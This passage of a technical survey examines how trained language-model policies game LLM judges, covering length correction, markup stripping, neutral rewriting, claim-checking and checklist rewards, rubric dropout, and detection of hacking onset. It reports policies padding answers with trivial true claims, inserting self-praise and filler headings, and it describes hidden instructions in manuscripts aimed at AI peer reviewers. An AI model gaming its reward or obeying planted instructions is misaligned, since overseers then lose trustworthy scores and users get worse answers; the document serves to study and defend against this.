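$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the request. The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long adds little. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the probabilities over all requests. The result estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

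As a made-up example, let $\theta$ and the difficulty term add up to −0.2, let $\phi$ be 1, and let the response be one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then about 0.76, and the formula gives logistic(0.56), or a 64% chance of winning. Without the length term it gives logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the response was the favourite only because of its length.

On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses, from 0.94 to 0.98, so by that measure it did not reduce accuracy. Several open models dropped in the rankings, which fits the hypothesis that developers had exploited the judge's preference for length.

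The same approach works for anything a program can count. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied it to people's votes in Chatbot Arena, and controlling for length and markdown changed the ranking of models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of a response. Arena's *sentiment control* warns that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Length raises the same problem. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes work that attributes the success of longer answers mainly to the additional information in them. If so, removing the whole effect of length would also remove credit for being thorough. The work it summarizes proposes comparing each response with a reference of similar length instead.

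Regression suits a leaderboard better than a reward because it estimates an average over hundreds of requests, whereas training needs a score for each output. A developer could subtract the predicted effect of length from each score, but the prediction is based on earlier outputs, and the policy's outputs change during training. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate is reliable only if each model has produced both short and long responses, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If a policy has learned to write only long responses, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the quality of the policy.

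The correction also adjusts only for the features on its list. The Llama policy that addressed its judge scored close to o3 even after the benchmark's style adjustment.

### Stripping markup with a fixed program

A markup stripper deletes the codes for headings, bold type and bullets from the output and passes the remaining words to the judge in uniform paragraphs. It does not interpret the text, so arguments in the output cannot change what it removes. It also takes little compute, and a developer can inspect exactly what it removes.

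Soumik recommends normalizing formatting before judging, but the nine strategies in the study only change the judge's prompt or combine several verdicts. The bias scores therefore suggest how much removing formatting might help, but they don't measure its effect. If two answers differ only in their formatting codes, removing the codes makes them identical, so the preference for one format has to disappear. In practice, answers written in markdown also tend to be worded differently, with short fragments where prose has full sentences, and this difference remains after the codes are removed. Length, tone and any self-praise in the output also remain.

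Some formatting carries meaning. In a table with empty cells, a number's position shows what it refers to, and flattening the table loses that information. Python code depends on its indentation. A careless script for removing markdown can also delete the asterisks from "2\*3\*4", because markdown uses the same character for emphasis. A developer can exempt tables and code blocks, but if the judge prefers formatted answers, training then rewards the policy for putting ordinary prose into tables.

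### Rewriting every output in one style

A rewriting model can remove much more, including tone, padding and characteristic phrasing. It is instructed to keep each output's content but change the style, and the judge sees only the rewritten version.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, but for a related task in which models decide whether a bank customer's complaint deserves no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Priest used 500 complaints, each in 36 versions that gave the same facts as if written by people of different ages, education levels, incomes and locations. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote all 18,000 texts in a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style. It was told to preserve every fact, claim and request, including how strongly and how certainly the customer had expressed each one.

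GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured complaints whose writers sounded college-educated or well-off. Rewriting the complaints reduced the advantage of sounding college-educated by 94% and of sounding well-off by 87%. To check that decisions still depended on the facts, Priest compared complaints with a strengthened case, such as a documented bank error, and complaints with a weakened one. Rewriting preserved 99% of the difference in outcome between them. A smaller repeat on 100 of the complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reductions, but the main result is encouraging for tasks where only the facts should count.

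The same rewriting worked badly for Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible remedy. Two of its gaps reversed and stayed almost as large, so it then favoured the younger-sounding and less educated-sounding versions. The standard style was also not neutral, because it made the texts more formal and less emotional. The rewritten texts also kept some of the original writer's characteristic vocabulary. A developer therefore needs to test a rewriter with the judge that will receive its output.

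Rewriting did not reliably make individual decisions more stable either. Two versions of one complaint could still lead to different decisions, probably because the model can also react to the wording of each rewrite. Averaging the decisions over three standard styles reduced this variation by 18% for GPT-4o-mini. Part of that reduction comes from averaging itself, which also triples the cost. In training, variation between versions would add noise to the reward.

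Two other studies measured how much rewriting reduces a judge's errors. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested how much judges favour their own answers. It had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in each pair in the same attractive or humorous style. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4% to 5.9%. A uniform style can therefore help even if it isn't plain. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format with the same logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points. The judge had trouble following the students' reasoning, which reformatting does not change.

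### Every fact, or only the core idea

The instruction to the rewriter determines what the judge can still assess. Priest's instruction is meant to preserve every claim and its strength. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell human ideas from machine ideas without relying on style. It used two more drastic prompts to rewrite sentences from reviews of scientific papers. One prompt removes first-person phrases, hedges, emphatic adjectives and variation in sentence length. The other reduces each sentence to a short statement of its core proposition and drops recommendations, comparisons and the reviewer's evaluation.

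The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 90% to about 60%. The rewriting therefore removed much of what the classifier had relied on, but this does not show that the meaning survived. Removing the hedge from "the baseline may be too weak" turns a suspicion into an assertion. If someone asks whether to refinance a mortgage, a rewriter that drops recommendations removes the answer and leaves nothing to grade. Deleting uncertainty would be especially harmful in training, because a policy that expressed its uncertainty could get the same score as one that stated guesses as fact.

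A developer can partly automate the check for factual changes. Priest had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare 150 rewritten complaints with the original texts, list every factual difference and mark any that could change the outcome. In an earlier test, each model had caught at least 98% of the changes Priest planted. At least one model flagged 6.5% of the rewritten texts, but both flagged only 0.2%. The models evidently differed on which changes matter, so the true error rate is uncertain.

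Existing collections of human preferences are a poor test of the whole method. Li and colleagues explain in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* that people chose between the original texts and judged style as well as content. If someone preferred an answer because it was livelier, that preference may no longer hold once both answers sound the same. A drop in agreement after rewriting could mean that the judge got worse, or that it stopped rewarding something people wanted. To measure how rewriting affects accuracy, a developer needs questions with objective answers or new human judgments of the rewritten texts.

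### A rewriter that repairs weak writing

Even a faithful rewriter can make a bad answer better. Priest's standard style puts events in chronological order, which is fair to a customer who tells the story badly. But if a policy gives the steps of a repair in a confusing order, the rewriter would correct that fault before the judge could see it.

Asking for a neutral rewrite does not prevent this. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models revise personal narratives and measured 13 features of style. The features shifted by an average of 1.11 standard deviations when the models were told to improve the text, and by 1.16 when they were told only to rewrite it. Every feature moved in the same direction under both prompts. An instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift only partly. The study did not measure quality, but it suggests that models smooth the style of whatever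 they rewrite.

Suppose a judge gives up to 5 points for content and up to 5 for clarity. A clear answer gets 4 + 4, and a muddled one with the same content gets 4 + 1. If the rewriter leaves both with a 4 for clarity, both score 8, and the policy no longer gains by writing clearly, even though its users would still receive the muddled original.

Ambiguity creates a similar problem. "Restart the modem and the router if the light is red" could mean restarting the modem in every case or only when the light is red. The rewriter has to choose a reading, and if it picks the sensible one, the policy gets credit for an instruction it didn't give.

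Priest's test for facts suggests a way to measure this. A developer could take good answers, damage copies of them by scrambling the order or making references unclear, and run both versions through the rewriter. If the judge then scores the two versions almost equally, the rewriter is hiding faults that matter to users. Giving users the rewritten text would remove the mismatch between what they see and what the judge sees, but the policy could then come to depend on the rewriter.

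### When style is part of the task

Neutralization works best when the same content in other words would serve the user equally well. This is true of factual replies and of most of a customer-support answer, since the customer mainly needs the right steps, amounts and deadlines. Tone still matters to an angry customer, so a developer can score it separately on the original text and give that score a small weight. With a weight of 10%, a reply that wrongly gets full marks for tone can gain at most a tenth of the total scale.

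Some requests specify form, such as a reply of at most 50 words or a comparison in a table. A program should check these requirements on the original output, because stripping or rewriting removes the evidence. The program can confirm that there is a table with four columns, but a judge has to see the table to assess whether its layout makes the comparison easy to follow.

The line breaks and the sound of the words are part of a poem, so a prose paraphrase leaves out almost everything a reader would want to assess. Paraphrasing a joke causes the same problem. "My neighbour never gossips. She told me so herself, right after she told me about everyone else" depends on holding back the contradiction until the end. The paraphrase "The neighbour gossips but denies it" is accurate but not funny. A judge that saw only the paraphrase would have no basis for preferring the original to a much worse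 joke about the same neighbour.

Many requests call for both kinds of quality. A judge can check the names and dates in a wedding speech using a plain rewritten copy. To assess whether the speech is moving, however, the judge has to read the policy's original wording, including any passages written to impress the judge.

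## Research reports scored by extracted claims and by checklists

A research report contains names, dates and figures that a judge can check without the original wording. A developer can therefore show the judge only a list of the report's factual claims, which is a stricter limit than rewriting the report in a plain style. With a checklist, the judge usually reads the whole report but answers only narrow questions about it. Developers have trained policies with both kinds of reward, and policies have learned to exploit both.

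### From a report to a list of claims

The method goes back to *FActScore* (2023), which splits a text into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each) and measures the share that a knowledge source supports. Wei and colleagues' SAFE (2024) checks the facts with Google Search, according to the survey of related benchmarks in *HalluLens* (2025).

Suppose a company history contains the sentence "Founded in 1998, it moved to Leeds six years later, a bold decision that saved the firm." A typical pipeline handles it in six steps:

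1. A language model splits the sentence into claims about the founding, the move, the boldness of the decision and its effect.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "it" with the company's name and "six years later" with 2004.
3. The model drops whatever nobody could check, such as "bold".
4. A search engine or a database supplies evidence for each remaining claim.
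5. A language model compares each claim with its evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
6. A formula combines the labels into a score.

Not every system includes the third step. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), FActScore and SAFE try to verify every atomic claim, whereas *VERISCORE* (2024) keeps only those that describe a single event or state and that a reliable outside source could confirm. The claim that the move saved the firm is difficult under either rule, because it is a conclusion from several facts and no single page is likely to confirm or refute it.

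Long reports also require a lot of searching. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to group related claims, decide when to search, and reuse evidence it has already found.

This view leaves little room for persuasion because it omits tone, headings and confident phrasing. A VeriScore-style extractor should also drop a sentence that calls the report thorough, since it doesn't describe an event that an outside source could confirm. But the extractor still reads the whole report, and a policy may produce text that misleads it.

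### Counting towards a target

If a report contains $C$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is $P = S/C$. FActScore averages this share over a model's responses, and its paper warns that a model can score higher by abstaining or by stating fewer facts. A fair score should also include recall, the share of the relevant facts that the report covers, but nobody can list every relevant fact for an open question. SAFE therefore measures recall against a target of $K$ supported claims, and VeriScore adopted the same formula:

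$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is zero if no claim has support. With $K = 30$, three reports compare as follows:

| Report | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1 at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with four unsupported claims | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Short and accurate | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Short, plus 18 trivial true claims | 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

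The target penalizes the short report as intended. But adding 18 useless statements such as "Leeds is a city in England" to the short report raises its score above the long report's.

The choice of $K$ also strongly affects the score. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in responses from the same domain. HalluLens reports a score for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at $K=64$ and 66.4 at $K=178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but its F1 at $K=64$ was only 73.5.

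### A policy that answered with immigration law

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses claim checking as a reward for reinforcement learning. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for training. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verification in parallel.

In an early experiment, the policy was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts on that subject. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

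Their final reward has three terms:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats the starting model's answer}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number with support. The $\lambda$ term rewards detail. For the $\mu$ term, a language model compares the answer with one from the policy's starting model and awards either the full $\mu$ or nothing. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several reward weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. They measured how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, using GPT-4o as the judge, which was not the judge used in training.

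| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and comparison ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

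The policy rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision and made 63% more supported claims than the starting model, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers in most cases. Chen and colleagues found that the policy had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Policies therefore do learn in practice to add the kind of padding shown in the worked example.

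The formula also helps explain why the weights matter. Adding 18 trivial claims to the short report raises the first term from 12/13 to 30/31, a gain of about 0.045. The detail term adds another 0.009 with $\lambda = 0.01$, or 0.087 with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the padding makes the report lose a comparison it would have won, the score drops by 0.1. In that case, padding lowers the net score by about 0.05 with the smaller weight and raises it by about 0.03 with the larger one, which is consistent with the win rates in the last two rows.

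This repair partly gives up the restriction, because the judge that makes the comparison reads the complete final answer, including any text written to impress it. The low weight limits the damage, since fooling that judge adds at most 0.1, while the precision term can approach 1. The study has no human evaluation, which Chen and colleagues considered too expensive, and its benchmark answers are much shorter than a full research report. It therefore gives stronger evidence that rewarding claims alone is dangerous than that the repaired reward is safe.

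*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) doesn't count claims. It gives a reward of 1 if evidence supports everything in the response and 0 otherwise. In the example, the short report gets 1 with or without the padding, so extra claims can't raise the reward but could lower it. But the long report gets 0 for its four unsupported claims, the same as a fabricated report, and the safest answer is a very short one. To keep answers useful, the method also penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats this reward and Chen and colleagues' as the two representative designs and uses both as baselines.

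### What a list of true claims leaves out

Suppose a town asks whether to replace its lead pipes all at once or in stages. A report gives correct costs, dates and health data, then recommends the option that is worse by its own figures. An extractor like VeriScore's would drop the recommendation because it is not an event or a state. A judge given only the extracted claims could find support for all of them, but it would miss the contradiction between the recommendation and the figures.

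Extracting claims also removes emphasis, so a report that opens with the main health risk can produce the same list of claims as one that mentions it in a footnote. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists FActScore's assumptions: every atomic fact is equally important, nobody could dispute whether the source supports it, and the source's statements neither conflict nor overlap. But people often commission research because sources do conflict. The most valuable sentence in a report may explain that two studies disagree because one tested infants and the other adults. Splitting that sentence into separate claims about each study keeps the facts but loses the explanation for the disagreement.

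A relevance filter could restore some of what is missing by discarding claims that do not bear on the question. If it removed all 18 trivial claims, the short report's score would return to 0.57. The policy also has less room to persuade a filter that sees one claim at a time than a judge that reads the whole answer. But a claim's relevance often depends on the argument it belongs to. A general fact about immigration law could be padding in one biography and necessary background in another.

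The usual pipeline accepts a claim if it finds support anywhere, even if the report cites the wrong page or an invented one. A developer could add a citation check by having the extractor keep each claim with its citation, then testing whether the cited page supports the claim. Readers could then trust the references, but a padded report with accurate citations would still pass.

A target number of claims also doesn't show which facts a report left out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the count with a factual checklist that measures coverage, and estimates truthfulness with a reward model instead of a web search. A checklist about Leon Wildes would presumably not include facts about immigration law. But the reward is tied to what the starting model already knows and can state correctly, so it is a poor measure of whether a report found something new.

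### Checklists narrow the question

With a checklist, or rubric, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. In the studies below, the judge reads the complete response, so the checklist does not restrict its input. The judge still sees any self-praise, but self-praise can raise the reward only by leading the judge to mark a specific criterion as met. This protects less than removing the text would. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding rubrics to a non-reasoning judge did not prevent hacking.

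The criteria can be odd. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reproduce a rubric from their training data for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of its 16 criteria requires a brief, direct answer. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury, each used twice. A parent who wanted an age range would be unlikely to choose a response that met all 16 criteria.

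### Credit for criteria that the response does not meet

A checklist can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because the criteria omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these causes. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. It compared both judges with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which supplied no training reward. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

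Every 25 training steps, the study identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The true rates are probably higher, because a wrong credit counts only if the whole panel rejects it.

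The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36.0% of 53,447 cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the response had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. A report can benefit from such mistakes by mentioning many relevant subjects, even without a false ending or a plea for a high score.

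The lower rate for gpt-oss-120b means only that it is much better than GPT-4o-mini at applying detailed medical and science criteria to this Qwen policy's responses. It is not safe in general, since it misjudged the Llama policy's refusals.

### Better checklist scores and worse answers

Next, the study tested whether correct use of the checklist would be enough. The full panel compared responses from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against those from the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not.

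On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The panel's judgement without the rubric is not ground truth either, but a general preference for long answers would have favoured the trained policy, whose responses were much longer than the starting model's.

The likely cause is an imbalance in the criteria. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a topic, a statement, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to verified correctness or to the absence of something undesirable. Over training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include far more easily than all the ways it could be misleading, bloated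 or wrong.

The number of claims in the responses also rose, as did the number of incorrect ones. This finding is correlational, and the study did not test whether changing the balance of criteria would fix the problem. Still, it shows how the two methods could complement each other. A claim checker can catch a false statement that earns credit on a checklist for mentioning the right topic, and a checklist can withhold credit for irrelevant facts.

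### Finding the step at which hacking began

Stopping training in time would avoid much of the damage, but the reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In both runs with GPT-4o-mini, the reward peaked at or near the last check, even though the panel's scores had already stopped improving.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that doesn't need a judge. The study put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions, and measured the probability the policy assigned to their words with and without the rubric. If the two probabilities are close, the policy already tends to write what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them.

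Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that makes it easier to establish when hacking starts. An ordinary judge gives a clean score, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing phrase. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives the sum as its reward. The researchers can then see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

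They defined the onset as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Six of the eight runs developed hacking. For each, they calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds of finding the feature in successful outputs divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful outputs.

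| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Following instructions: format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Following instructions: particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Health: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Health: particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health: blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

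Policies found a rewarded feature sooner if it already tended to occur in good answers. Training reinforces such a feature along with the good work around it. Self-praise was associated with poor answers and took longest to emerge, but it did the most harm. The health policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. A short trial run could therefore miss the most damaging behaviour.

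The last column shows estimates from a language-model agent that received the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores. It compared early outputs with late ones, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The comparison covers only runs in which a single bonus was planted and hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms or performance on the mixed biases of a real judge.

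### Removing criteria at random

A fixed checklist rewards the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried removing a random part of the criteria each time, leaving at least three. All responses to one prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Their intuition is that dropout adds more noise to an advantage that depends on one criterion than to one spread over many. If each criterion stays with probability $1-f$, the variance of a response's advantage over the others in its group, before rescaling, is

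$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between the response's mark on criterion $k$ and the group's average mark. Suppose one response gains 1 point from a single criterion, and another gains 0.1 from each of ten. With $f=0.5$, both keep an expected advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.50 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Training should then reinforce the broad improvement more steadily. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

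They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the policy on benchmarks with different prompts and rubrics. The medical benchmark was the hard part of HealthBench, and the science benchmark was ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

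| Criteria removed | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, every science response late in training ran to the length limit, and the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The policy trained without dropout peaked near step 200, where it scored ten points higher on science than the best dropout policy did later. Stopping at the right time therefore mattered more than dropout, although dropout reduces the harm if a developer stops too late. Dropout did not improve citations. When Claude graded the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies at step 600, they met fewer than 1% of the citation criteria, with or without dropout.

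Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7, slightly below the score without dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of the task. Giving more weight to criteria on which the responses differed scored even lower, at 27.0.

Nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, whose two runs had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The score without dropout was 23.2, so one run showed a gain of three points and the other showed none. The seven-point gain on science is more convincing, but it also comes from single runs.

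Checklists often repeat a requirement in different words, so after dropout removes one copy, another can still reward a shortcut. If three criteria state the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping similar criteria as a block removes them all 50% of the time. Block dropout improved Claude's late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout. The largest gain comes from the medical setting with repeated runs, but independent dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs there.

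### Attacking a checklist before training

Dropout does not change the criteria, even if they omit something essential. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for omissions before training starts. In one of its examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor has a language model write a response that meets every criterion in a rubric but contains a serious defect. The attack succeeds only if the rubric's judge gives the response full marks and another judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the flawed response loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

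On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.09% of the time on average. The best competing method reached 73.97%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt reached 70.11%. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing the flawed response. The repairs did more than lengthen the rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

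Three small policies trained with these rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. Their caution is appropriate because GPT-4.1, which the Llama policy had also fooled, judged those comparisons. The attacker is also a prompted model that gets a few attempts per rubric, while a policy in training tries thousands of responses.

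Checklists can also change during training. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace criteria that every current output already meets, since these no longer affect which response training favours. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures. Replacements that penalized flaws in the current scripts raised the average score from 71.98 to 75.80, while replacements that rewarded desirable qualities raised it to 73.96. The greater gain from penalizing flaws fits the shortage of such criteria in the medical and science rubrics. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also scored the final scripts, which could have favoured the method, though human preferences also supported the gain. The study did not test reward hacking.

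### Limiting what is read or what is asked

| | Claim list | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | Single claims and evidence for them | Usually the whole report |
| What it decides | Whether the evidence supports each claim | Whether the report meets each criterion |
| What a policy can add for reward | Easy true statements | Content that appears to meet a criterion, even if it is false |
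| What earns no credit | Argument, emphasis and advice | Anything that no criterion covers |

A developer can combine the two methods by comparing the supported claims with a list of required facts. Suppose the list has 30 facts and the short report covers 12 of them. The 18 trivial claims match nothing on the list, so recall stays at 0.40 and the score at 0.57. A false statement on a required topic gets no credit because the evidence does not support it. To check each match, the judge needs to see only a claim and a required fact, so a policy has little opportunity to persuade it.

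However, someone has to write that list before the research is done, so it may leave out a report's best finding if nobody expected it. The combined score still doesn't measure whether the recommendation about the lead pipes follows from the figures. A developer can add that as a criterion, but then the judge has to read the whole argument as the policy wrote it.

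## Extractors and summarizers as a second model that can be misled

Claim lists, neutral rewrites and summaries are meant to keep the policy's own words away from the judge. But the model that produces them has to read those words, so it becomes the new target. The policy earns reward for text that makes this model write a flattering summary, just as it does for text that sways the judge.

Adding an extractor can lower or raise the judge's false accept rate. In Lyu and colleagues' formula for exposure, a trick's chance of reinforcement depends on that rate. With an extractor in between, the rate becomes the product $e \cdot j$, where $e$ is the share of attempts in which the extractor passes on the favourable content and $j$ is the share of those that the judge then accepts. Suppose a judge reading the full output accepts a trick 60% of the time, but accepts 90% of the attempts an extractor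 passes on. An extractor that passes on 20% of attempts lowers the false accept rate to 18%, while one that passes on 80% raises it to 72%. The judge may well accept more of what it sees when an extractor is used, because a boast restated in a neutral summary no longer looks like a boast.

### Obeying, repeating and omitting

In one example, a policy writes a report for a school choosing a water filter, and an extractor summarizes the report in 100 words for the judge. The extractor can fail by obeying text in the report, such as an instruction for any summarizing model to give a favourable account. It can also present an unsupported claim as fact, for example by repeating the report's claim that independent tests confirmed the filter's performance without mentioning that the report cites no tests. Or it can omit a fault, for example by giving only the recommendation when a table in the report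 shows that the recommended filter does not remove lead.

Only obedience requires text aimed at the extractor. Repetition and omission also happen with honest reports, so a policy can discover them while writing normally, and training then favours claims that the summary repeats and faults that it omits. A detector of grader-directed text would find nothing in either case. A claim checker might catch the invented tests, but it too depends on a model that splits the report into claims. A more capable judge doesn't solve the problem either, because it never sees the original report. A strong judge can similarly inherit the errors of a cheap checker it relies on.

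### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

The best-documented attacks of this kind come from scientists. Some peer reviewers paste manuscripts into a chatbot and base their reviews on its answer, and some authors have hidden instructions to the chatbot in their manuscripts. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported such instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries (Crouse, 2025, *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*). All 17 were on arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet passed peer review. According to Smithsonian magazine, Nature found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

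*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts and sorted the prompts into four types. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The manuscripts' authors had set the text in white on a white page or in a microscopic font. Much of the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that they copied it from one another. Lin calls the count a lower bound, because an author can include the text in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

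Some authors defended the text as a trap for reviewers who broke a ban on AI. Lin rejects this explanation because a real trap would expose the reviewer without including a request for praise.

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, learned of the practice after choosing its 2025 papers. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls it scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to use language models, and compares it to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. The organizers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They reported the authors to ICML's board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ruled for 2026 that planting such text is attempted collusion, and that both the authors and the reviewer are accountable if it results in a positive review.

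Conferences then adopted the technique themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, asking any language model to include two phrases in its review. ICML drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. It found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers.

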